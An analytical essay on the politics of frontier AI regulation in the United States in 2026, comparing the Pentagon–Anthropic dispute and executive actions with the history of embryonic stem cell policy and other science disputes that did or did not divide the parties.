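On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, and Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The administration still described its policy as hands-off, although it had taken one company's best models off the market that summer.

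### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's conflict with the administration had begun earlier in the year. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. He and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

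Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case went to Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety, and noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also blocked Trump's ban on using Anthropic anywhere in the government.

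The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, a Trump appointee, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. He rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two courts' rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same dispute.

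Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this one (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

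The case concerns weapons and surveillance, so its outcome will not settle how the government treats catastrophic AI risk. It may affect voters more, because when a Republican president accuses a company of putting its ideology before American lives, his supporters could take that as their party's position on AI safety in general.

### How the stem cell record compares

Presidents acted without Congress on both stem cells and AI, but for different reasons. Congress passed two bills to widen stem cell funding, and Bush vetoed both. Congress has sent no president a bill on frontier AI. A veto shows voters where a president stands and puts members of Congress on record, and no decision on AI has done this as clearly.

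Presidents also had stronger legal authority on stem cells, because they were deciding how to spend money that Congress had given them. On AI, Biden relied on a 1950 law, while Trump's officials used laws on exports and purchasing. According to Just Security, any attempt to require a licence for every new model without a plausible basis in statute would quickly fail in court.

Courts may also be less likely to uphold such decisions now. Obama's stem cell policy survived *Sherley v. Sebelius* partly because of *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned. A judge would therefore have to decide independently whether using a model remotely counts as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the June letter, but Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which left little time for a ruling.

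The plaintiffs differ as well. The scientists in *Sherley* sued to stop the government from funding research they thought was wrong. In the AI cases, a company is fighting a blacklisting, a customer wanted its model back, and an advocacy group wants to read a document. None has asked a judge to decide whether building advanced AI is wrong.

States acted on their own in both disputes. California set aside money for the embryonic stem cell research that Bush would not fund. On AI, states have written rules instead of spending money. Those rules can bind companies that sell across the country, which gives a president a reason to stop them. Trump has told the Justice Department to take states to court, which Bush did not need to do over California's money. DWT thought states were certain to challenge any concrete steps Trump took.

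### Whether party explains the swings

The presidency has changed parties only once since Biden signed his AI order, and Trump immediately reversed Biden's main AI policy. This one case fits the stem cell pattern, but it would be stronger evidence if the new policy had then stayed in place.

Bush kept his cutoff date for stem cell funding for more than seven years. Trump ordered a review of AI models before release about 16 months after abolishing Biden's reporting rules, and his government then went further than Biden had by forcing two models off the market. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of decisions about individual companies without clear rules. The same party was still in office, so something else must have changed the policy.

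The most likely cause is the models' capabilities. Mythos appeared in April, and the June order focused on cyberattacks. A grudge against Anthropic may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because officials also restricted OpenAI's model. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The coming midterms may also have mattered, since most voters wanted stronger safeguards.

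If alarming models can lead a Republican president towards the kind of review his party had denounced, Republican opposition to such reviews is weaker than Bush's objection to destroying embryos. New evidence about the usefulness of embryonic cells did not change Bush's mind, because his objection did not depend on how useful they were. Trump objected that rules slow the industry down, and a serious enough danger can outweigh that.

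Positions on executive power do not divide neatly by party either. Shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Conner, writing for a liberal think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to judicial review. He worries about how Trump might use a power not written into law, for instance by naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving the Democrats out.

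A Democratic president who takes office in 2029 would inherit the framework unless Trump drops it first. Obama had a ready alternative to Bush's policy because his party had already voted for it twice, but Democrats have no agreed policy on frontier AI. Under Conner's argument, a successor could publish the rules and keep the reviews. Abolishing the reviews outright would follow the stem cell pattern more closely, but that seems unlikely because Democratic voters are more worried about AI than Republican voters.

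## Who holds the technology, and what happens if government does nothing

Tom McClintock, a California Republican, opposed a plan for the state to pay for stem cell research when he was a state senator in 2004. In 2026, as a member of Congress, he wanted as little government involvement in AI as possible. A preference for small government would explain both positions, but less government meant less money for stem cell research, while for AI it means fewer limits on the companies building it.

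"No one has a right to receive federal funding", as The New Atlantis puts it, so research that relies on federal grants stops unless officials decide to fund it. A company that trains an AI model with its own money can proceed if government does nothing.

### Public grants and private capital

Nearly 82% of the NIH's budget goes to universities and other outside research institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The budget was $49.2 billion in 2023, so these institutions received about $40 billion. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising the same amount in a single funding round. Two months earlier Microsoft had said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one financial year, more than the whole NIH budget.

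The NIH spent $306 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2019, under 1% of its budget, and said in January 2026 that its support had generally levelled off since then. A university laboratory that depends on this money cannot easily replace it.

The government pays for AI research too, though seldom the kind that produces frontier models. The NIH alone spent $2.3 billion on AI in 2023, according to *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*, more than triple what it spent four years earlier, after inflation. This money goes to medical research, so if Congress attached a rider to it like the one on embryos, medical researchers would lose their grants and the companies building frontier AI would barely be affected.

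### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Political scientists call any stage where someone can block a policy change a veto point. A federal bill faces several, since a committee must approve it, party leaders must schedule a vote, a majority of the House must pass it, 60 senators must usually agree to end debate, and the president must sign it. George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people have to agree and as their views move further apart.

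Keith Krehbiel applied a similar idea to Congress by asking whose vote decides the outcome. If the 100 senators are lined up from most supportive of a bill to most opposed, the 60th must prefer the bill to existing law for it to pass, and the 67th must too if the president vetoes it. The stem cell bill that Bush vetoed in 2006 had the support of the 60th senator but not the 67th, and opponents of the research kept his limits.

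People who want laws against catastrophic AI risk have to win at every stage. Even if all 42 senators whom Amram counted as taking the danger seriously supported the same bill, they would need another 18 to end debate. They would then need either the president's signature or seven more votes for the Senate to override a veto.

| | Embryonic stem cell research under Bush | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
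| Default | No federal grants for work on new cell lines | Companies keep building and releasing models |
| Who gains from stalemate | Opponents of the research | Companies and investors who want few rules |
| Government's main tools | Grants and the conditions attached to them | Export controls, purchasing, voluntary testing, state laws |
| Who pays for lobbying | Patients' families, philanthropists and research institutions against churches and anti-abortion groups | AI companies and investors, on both sides |

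The side that benefits from government inaction can change. For eight years, opponents blocked funding for research on new lines because inaction favored them and they also held the White House. Once Obama removed the cutoff date in 2009, the NIH could pay for that research, and opponents had to win in court or in Congress to stop it, but they failed in both.

Opponents of embryo research won one lasting victory, the Dickey-Wicker rider, which they attached to a spending bill that Congress could not easily do without. AI campaigners could use the yearly defence bill in a similar way. In late 2025, House Republican leaders considered using it to block state AI laws, but they dropped the idea. A condition on spending binds only those who want the money, so it could change what the Pentagon buys from an AI company without changing what the company builds for everyone else.

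### How scientists got round the federal limits

Embryonic stem cell research was partly private from the beginning. Geron helped pay for the Wisconsin work and in return received exclusive commercial rights to some of the cell types that scientists could grow from the first human lines. The university's alumni foundation held the patents. Scientists elsewhere who wanted to work without federal money needed their own backer.

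They also needed somewhere else to work, because Bush's policy barred scientists from using equipment bought with a federal grant on an ineligible line. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes researchers raising private money and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, said this took time and resources from other things. "I would say that I'm limiting my effort in this field," he told the magazine.

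California offered a much larger alternative. In November 2004, on the day Bush won re-election, 59% of the state's voters approved Proposition 71. It authorized $3 billion in state borrowing for stem cell research over ten years, gave priority to work on human embryonic stem cells, and wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign and gave it $3 million. Supporters raised about $25 million and opponents about $400,000.

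Spread evenly, Proposition 71 came to $300 million a year, slightly more than the NIH spent in total on embryonic stem cell research under Bush's policy. California's money could also pay for other kinds of stem cell work, however. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), the agency the measure created, began to run out of money in 2019. A second measure, worth $5.5 billion, passed in 2020 with 51% of the vote (Zimmer, *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency*). CIRM approved a research budget of $662 million for 2026–27, its largest ever, which also covers gene therapy (CIRM, 2026).

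The Times of San Diego attributes the agency's record pace of funding to its legal isolation from the Trump administration. But the blog post *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025) warned that California could not make up the loss if the NIH stopped paying for embryonic stem cell research.

Unlike California's voters, New Jersey's rejected a plan to borrow money for stem cell research. The November 2007 measure would have raised $450 million, and the state already funded some of this research. According to a summary on Big Think, opponents used the slogan "Loan to Clone", which combined objections to public debt and to cloning. That October, priests across the state read out a letter in which its five Catholic bishops asked people to pray for the measure's defeat. Turnout was around 32% in the counties that voted no, and averaged 22% in the five that clearly voted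 yes. By one calculation, the measure would have passed easily if four of those five had matched their 2003 turnout.

### How much the limits slowed the research

Two studies seem at first to disagree. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited the founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists discovered at about the same time and that Bush's policy did not affect. After 2001, American work on embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003. Output recovered between 2004 and 2007, mostly because of scientists at elite universities, who found other funding, and those with foreign partners.

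*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect. American scientists contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers it identified on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

The two findings are compatible. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in the first five years, so a large early shortfall has little effect on the total for the decade.

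Their figures also hint that Bush's limits held back American research. Ten countries, including Germany and Japan, restricted the research itself, and they produced 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference, which left room for other countries to gain. The 34 countries with flexible rules produced 54% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 37% of those on RNA interference. The American share was the same in both fields, but its share of the embryonic stem cell papers might have been higher without Bush's limits.

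Funding and collaboration shifted to places where the rules allowed the research. States gave $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007. Publications then rose sharply in states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never funded it, although the funding states, such as California and Massachusetts, were already strong in research. Almost 30% of the American papers had a foreign co-author. American scientists worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

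Withholding federal money slowed American research for a few years and hurt scientists at less wealthy universities most. It did not stop the research, even though universities depended on grants far more than AI companies do.

### The substitute that lowered the stakes

James Thomson, who led the 1998 Wisconsin team, also led one of the two groups that announced reprogrammed skin cells in 2007. Shinya Yamanaka led the other, in Japan. Moral discomfort helped lead Yamanaka to this technical answer to the dispute over embryos. He later said that when he looked at an embryo, he realised how little it differed from his daughters and thought there must be another way.

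Scientists took up reprogrammed cells quickly, partly because a laboratory can make them from a patient's own tissue. In 2019 the NIH spent $563 million on human reprogrammed cells, nearly twice what it spent on human embryonic ones. *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells* (Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues, 2023) found that clinical studies had been switching to reprogrammed cells since 2018. *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* reports that a keyword search of trial registries in June 2024 returned 164 results for reprogrammed cells and 73 for embryonic ones.

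Reprogrammed cells are an imperfect substitute for embryonic ones. The ISSCR says that researchers still use embryonic cells as the benchmark for checking reprogrammed ones, and that treatments made from embryonic cells have reached late-stage trials for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes.

It also gave the research's opponents a new argument. In 2001 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who supported the research, wrote that he would "gladly" use equally flexible cells from another source, even at extra expense, to avoid offending people who disagreed. Louttit quoted this to the NIH in 2026 as a reason to stop paying for embryonic cells now that another source exists. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic groups asked the agency to end the funding and the president to revoke or replace Obama's order.

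Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) reports that the ISSCR replied that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since federal money already cannot pay for that. Scientific and religious groups were still far apart 19 years after the discovery, but far fewer people were following the dispute.

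Voters also stayed divided, and Gallup still found a wide gap between the parties in 2026. Reprogrammed cells gave politicians less reason to fight about embryos but did not end the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

### Whether limits on AI would leak

The clearest parallel is competition from other countries. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance over embryonic cells as an opportunity for their own countries. People who warn that AI rules would hand the lead to China make the same prediction. The stem cell record only partly supports them. Other countries did gain, but the United States still published about four times as many papers as Britain, which came second.

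Limits on AI could be easier to get around in one respect. Some companies, including Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, have published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model or alter it. A government can order a company to shut off a model that customers reach over the internet, but it has no practical way to recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

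In another respect, limits on AI may be harder to evade than limits on stem cell research were. A scientist in a state without stem cell funding could continue the work with a partner in Toronto or by taking a job in San Francisco. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can design or make, so it is hard to move the work without anyone noticing. California's stem cell money helped scientists in California, but a state's AI rules can affect a company that does business there, wherever its offices are.

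A technical substitute would have to keep what people want from AI and remove what frightens them. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, has proposed one candidate, a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system might help find new medicines. But customers who want software to do a week of work unattended would still buy systems that pursue goals, and much of the worry about losing control of AI is about systems that act for a long time without supervision.

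Reprogramming lowered the stakes of the stem cell fight because scientists could get the property they valued, a cell's ability to become any tissue, without using an embryo. It was also easy to verify that a skin cell had come from skin. Nobody has a comparably simple test for whether a powerful AI system is safe. A safety method that convinced most experts could lower the stakes in the same way, but people would first have to agree that it worked, and they could split along party lines over that too.

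### What government can do without a new law

AI development continues by default if government does nothing, but this default is weaker than it looks, since officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without any new statute. Export law already reverses the default, because a company needs a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China and can't sell them there if the Commerce Department does nothing. This slows foreign developers but leaves American ones free to continue.

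The government is also a customer, so it could refuse to buy from any company that skipped safety tests. Some companies would probably change their practices to keep the business. But in the best-known use of this power so far, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its model.

Government inaction favours AI's critics in fights over data centers. Developers usually need local permits and a grid connection, so opponents can win by blocking a project, as they did in nearly all of the data center ballot measures of November 2026. This may help explain why so much AI politics is about data centers. Critics have to get a bill through Congress to regulate a model, but may need only a majority of the county to stop a data center. The company can then look for another county, much as stem cell scientists looked for other states.

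Courts also act without Congress. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025, and a large enough award in such a case could change how companies design chatbots. Lawsuits can address harms that have already happened, but they are little use against a catastrophe after which nobody could sue.

Not all the companies want to go unregulated, either, and some of the people who could profit from a stalemate are spending money to end it. Anthropic funds one super PAC network and OpenAI's Greg Brockman funds a rival one, yet the heads of both companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, while a law would slow them all. Some rules would also cost small competitors more than large ones, so a large company can favour regulation for selfish reasons.

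### Whether private ownership will divide the parties

Private ownership could make a party split more likely because it turns AI risk into a question about regulating business, which Democrats and Republicans have argued over for generations. Voters who know nothing about AI can apply the views on regulation they already have. Voters could use their views on abortion in the same way to judge stem cell funding, but only some had firm views on abortion that matched their party's.

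Industry groups that want few rules could reinforce this with their money, which leaned Republican in 2026, because candidates who depend on donors have a reason to repeat the donors' arguments. Voters may already be changing, since Pew found that the party gap in distrust of AI companies opened only after 2024.

The opposing case starts from the same polling, in which more than half of Republicans still distrusted the companies in 2026. In the stem cell fights, questions about public money and private profit divided people less neatly by party than the choice between cures and embryos did. In California, the Republican Party and the Catholic Church opposed Proposition 71, but so did the Green Party, the state nurses' association and a campaign of abortion-rights supporters. New Jersey's opponents asked whether the bond would serve the public or "big biotech", and that argument appealed to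 newspaper editors as well as religious voters.

AI companies are larger and better known than any stem cell firm, so politicians in both parties should find it easier to appeal to distrust of them. Hawley already does this from the right and Sanders from the left. But shared distrust does not produce agreement on a bill. One voter may want to break up the companies, another may want to license them, and a third may distrust the government even more.

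The distrust seems strong enough to keep many Republican voters from defending the industry, but too vague to stop their leaders from doing so. If that is right, private ownership will probably divide politicians more than voters. A split among politicians would still matter, because from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, and for two years no law on frontier AI can pass without support from both parties. Companies that want no rules will need only enough disagreement to block a bill.

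## Which other science disputes divided the parties, and which did not

The stem cell dispute is a single case, and its causes might be unique to it. Americans have also argued about climate change, evolution, genetically modified crops and dangerous virus experiments. Only some of those arguments came to follow party lines.

### Six subjects in one survey

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, compared six topics using the combined 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey. For each topic, they estimated how people's answers varied with ideology, religion, education, trust in scientists, age, sex and race. They then tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives, or between religious liberals and fundamentalists, was wider among people who knew more. They measured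 knowledge by highest qualification, science courses taken and a science test.

| Subject | People analysed | Gap by ideology | Gap by religion | Wider gap among those who knew more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell funding | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | Yes | No |
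| Genetically modified food | 835 | No | No | No |

On stem cells, the gap between liberals and conservatives widened as knowledge increased, on all three measures of knowledge. The effect was small, accounting for 1% to 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The climate result comes from a sample of 141 people, though earlier studies had found the same pattern. Drummond and Fischhoff use "polarization" to mean a gap between groups, and they measured ideology, not party.

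Several explanations have been proposed for why educated people are more divided on some science disputes. They may be better at defending what they already believe, or more confident than their knowledge justifies. They may also be more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, fits this last explanation because some religious groups had taken positions on it but had not publicized them widely. Stem cells fit too, since college graduates divided by party before anyone else did.

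Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres found much less division in a later study, *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*. They asked samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans about 17 subjects that a separate group had expected to divide people politically. Only views on climate change and on whether gender can be ambiguous had a correlation above 0.2 with ideology or party in both samples (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Party made no difference to views on genetically modified food. Better reasoning pushed Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions on climate change, evolution and the Big Bang in the second sample, but on no subject in the first.

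Party division over science is less common than people assume, and education does not always widen it. But the study's 17 subjects included homeopathy, acupuncture and detox diets, which politicians seldom discuss, so the low rate of division is weak evidence about a subject already before Congress. The study did not cover stem cells.

### Climate change

Limits on greenhouse gases mean rules for business, and people who favour free markets are less likely to accept that human activity is warming the planet. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer, 2013) suggested a test of whether dislike of regulation fully explains this. If it did, conservatives should welcome genetically modified food, which offers business opportunities. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, they neither welcomed nor opposed it more than liberals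 did. A general attitude to business was therefore not enough to give conservatives a view on a particular technology.

For a dispute to divide the parties, someone also had to link the technology to a political attitude. Pennycook and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this link on climate change to conservative think tanks and politicians. A proposed remedy can also divide the parties more than the problem itself. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About* summarises research by Kafka and Campbell, who found that when people keep hearing about a problem alongside one side's solution, the other side may stop thinking the problem is important. Most AI polls still show Democrats and Republicans further apart on a pause than on whether a danger exists, which would be an early stage of the same process.

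Researchers disagree about why political leaders remain divided on climate. American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation* (2025) introduces an article co-written by the sociologist Dana Fisher that compares two explanations. In the first, climate beliefs have become part of political identity, so the two sides keep moving apart. In the second, politicians emphasize the disagreement when events put climate in the news, so it rises and falls. Voters may not follow the second pattern even if leaders do, because the party gap on stem cells in Gallup's polls outlasted most of the campaigning by well over a decade.

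### Genetically modified crops

Federal policy on genetically modified crops barely changed after a public scare in 2000, although the issue seemed to have what a political fight needs, including the scare itself, large companies and opponents who spoke of "Frankenfood." That September, a coalition of campaign groups announced that it had found StarLink, a corn that regulators had approved only for animals, in taco shells. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and the corn's developer, Aventis, faced losses estimated at $100 million.

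Nisbet and Huge trace this to decisions of the 1980s. The Reagan administration feared that Congress would pass a special biotechnology law, so in 1986 it divided responsibility among three existing agencies and created no new regulation. Officials would judge the product, not how it was made. They could consider short-term risks to health and the environment but not social or ethical objections. When the Food and Drug Administration approved a hormone that increases cows' milk production, for example, it ruled that it could not consider the economic effects.

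Newspaper coverage followed the agencies. Nisbet and Huge scored how prominent each frame was in 767 New York Times and Washington Post articles published between 1978 and 2004. A frame scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it was the main focus. The table compares the highest average score for any period with the two papers' stem cell coverage in 2001.

| | Modified crops, highest average | Stem cells, 2001 |
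|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Political strategy and conflict | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| Markets and competitiveness | 1.21 | 0.12 |

The two papers ran 155 articles on modified crops in 2000, the peak year, and nearly 500 on stem cells in 2001.

Several European countries fought bitterly over genetically modified crops, so the technology itself does not explain why the American debate stayed quiet. In those countries, consumer, labour and environmental groups had a say in the rules. But Nisbet and Huge cannot prove that technical news coverage kept Americans calm. Editors may have seen little to report when nobody had clearly come to harm, and the StarLink story broke during a very close presidential race.

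The parties' leaders also took similar positions on genetically modified crops. In 2003, George W. Bush made a moral case for the crops, urging European governments to accept them for the sake of Africans facing famine. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, repeatedly introduced bills to require labels, but they failed, and no presidential nominee made labeling a major issue.

Agencies can no longer handle AI quietly. Two presidents have issued orders about it, and candidates have argued over data centers. The secret review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 is closer to the biotechnology arrangement, but its secrecy has become a subject of lawsuits.

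### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but virologists have used it to make viruses spread more easily. In 2012 two NIH-funded teams published experiments in which altered bird flu passed between ferrets through the air. Supporters said such work helps the world prepare for pandemics. Critics feared that it could start one or show terrorists how to do so.

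The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how experts kept the argument among themselves. The government's biosecurity advisers first recommended leaving the exact mutations out of the two papers, then changed their minds. Officials and scientists worked on rules for the next 12 years, and in May 2024 the government published a framework meant to balance benefits against risks.

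By then Covid had changed the politics, because some people suspected the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and Americans' opinions about its origin had split along party lines. In May 2025 Trump signed an order restricting federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, which superseded the framework experts had spent years negotiating.

The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost because they treated a moral question that belonged to the whole country as a technical one they could settle themselves. That approach may have left them with few allies, but it had worked for eight years before the pandemic. Covid would probably have brought politicians in no matter how the scientists had behaved.

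The dispute over virus research resembles the one over catastrophic AI risk more closely than the stem cell dispute does, because experts disagreed about whether their own field might accidentally kill millions. It also shows that Republicans do not always oppose restrictions on technology. But virologists relied on federal grants, so the president could act against them much as Bush had acted on embryonic stem cell research.

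Forecasts of how science disputes will divide the parties can also fail. In 2014 Nisbet and Markowitz, in *Beyond Partisanship in Biopolitics*, expected coming arguments over the life sciences to blur party lines, because both parties contain people who think research moves too fast. That was reasonable given their stem cell data, but six years later Covid gave people a partisan reason to take sides.

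### What the divided disputes had in common

The table rates each dispute on four conditions that might divide the parties. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Dispute | Threat to one party's voters or funders | Moral or religious link | Party leaders campaigned on it | Costs people could see | Divided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Weak | Strong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Climate change | Strong | Weak | Yes | Some | Yes |
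| Gain-of-function research | Weak | Some | After Covid | Covid, for those who blamed a laboratory | Yes, on Covid's origin |
| Evolution | Weak | Strong | Seldom | No | Yes, by ideology and religion |
| Modified food | Weak | Weak | No | Few | No |
| Nanotechnology | Weak | Weak | No | No | No |

With six cases and four conditions, it is easy to find an explanation that fits, so the table can suggest causes but not test them. No single condition accounts for every result. Campaigns contributed little to the division over evolution, and climate change divided people without a strong religious link. But each subject that divided people had either a well-known religious objection or party leaders who took sides, and the two that did not had neither. This fits Drummond and Fischhoff's suggestion that people divide once they know where their group stands, whether they learn it from a church or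 a party.

### How AI scores

| Condition | AI at the end of 2026 | Confidence in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one party's voters or funders | Partly met, in both parties | Moderate |
| Moral or religious link | Weak, and not tied to one party | Moderate |
| National campaign | Not met | High, but only until the 2028 primaries |
| Visible costs | Strong for data centers, absent for catastrophe | High |

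Strict AI rules would hurt investors who mostly fund Republicans. On the Democratic side, the political scientist Kyle Saunders argues that AI threatens the value of a college degree, and graduates are now a core Democratic group. But he concedes in *AIPolitics 19* that older, whiter Democrats are the most hostile to AI, while younger and more highly educated ones are slightly more favourable. If Democrats opposed AI because they feared for their degrees, the young should be the most hostile, so although the threat is real, it does not yet follow party lines.

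The religious link could grow. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, largely to AI. According to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, Leo warned in it that AI can become "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Peter Thiel, an investor who funded Vice President JD Vance's campaigns, has worried that Vance is "too close to the pope". A religious argument like this might split Republicans rather than separate them from Democrats. Drummond and Fischhoff noted that Pope Francis's letter on climate might likewise have created a link that their older surveys could not detect.

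The rating for campaigns is the easiest to defend, since neither party ran on AI nationally in 2026. It is also the most likely to change, because a presidential nominee could give voters a clear position within months.

The burdens of data centers are already visible where companies build them. State of AI lists Virginia's 2025 governor's race and Georgia's elections for utility regulators as contests where data centers were a central issue, and Saunders reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council over one. These burdens fall on both parties' voters, so they have led to local revolts more than they have divided the parties. Catastrophic AI risk has not yet imposed a visible burden. If a serious accident happened, voters' views of who was to blame might depend on who held office, as with Covid.

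### Forecasts that division will come by default

Several writers think that almost any new issue ends up dividing the parties. The newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths calls questions about the use of AI "blank slates" and predicts that they will eventually divide people, as cryptocurrency did, though the left in one country might take the side that the right takes in another. Genetically modified food is a counterexample, since it went decades in the United States without dividing the parties.

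In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) explain how AI might become a partisan issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early laws won support from both parties because neither party owned the issue and sponsors could choose a favorable way to present their bills. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants presented it as a matter of open government rather than criminal justice reform.

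They identify four things that can set off a party fight: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for each side, and which older dispute the issue joins. They think the chances for cooperation are shrinking as lobbyists organise and legislators move from mild rules, such as disclosure, to stronger ones. The explanation is persuasive, but the evidence comes only from bills that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, and the laws concerned subjects such as policing rather than catastrophic risk.

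Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, predicted that the gap between the parties would widen because Republicans were quicker to adopt AI in politics. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their view that the parties' stances on regulation follow their "historical positions on technology". This explains the White House's position better than Hawley's. A party's use of AI is also a poor guide to how much its voters fear it, since a party can use a chatbot to write advertisements while its voters worry about extinction.

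### Forecasts that AI will cut across the parties

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a* (2026) argues that the useful division is between populists and institutionalists, not between humans and machines. Saunders's *AIPolitics 18* develops a similar idea by sorting politicians, donors and activists into four factions:

- Democrats against AI, such as Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders
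- Democrats for it, such as Gavin Newsom and the investor Reid Hoffman
- Republicans against it, such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon
- Republicans for it, such as Marc Andreessen and JD Vance

The labels are rough, since Saunders lists Alex Bores among the pro-AI Democrats even though the industry's super PAC fought to defeat him. The larger problem is that the map, as Saunders says, describes political insiders rather than voters. Republican leaders were also split over stem cells in 2004, yet voters still divided along party lines.

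The economist Arnold Kling replied that most voters will add AI to the causes their party already has. He predicted that anyone who speaks in favour of AI at the 2028 Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall". Saunders largely agreed about voters and expects them to treat AI the way they treated trade and immigration. He thinks the division would harden if unemployment rose by about two points and people clearly blamed AI, or if the revolt against data centers spread. Even if Kling is right about the convention, that would be limited evidence about voters in general, because convention delegates divide more sharply than ordinary voters on nearly everything.

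Some people in the AI safety community expect more disorder. They predict that graduates will strike to protect their jobs while business owners and manual workers welcome cheap AI. They also expect fake accounts to flood the internet and protest to move to the streets. The rural revolts against data centers don't fit this prediction well, because many of the protesters are the business owners and manual workers who were expected to welcome AI.

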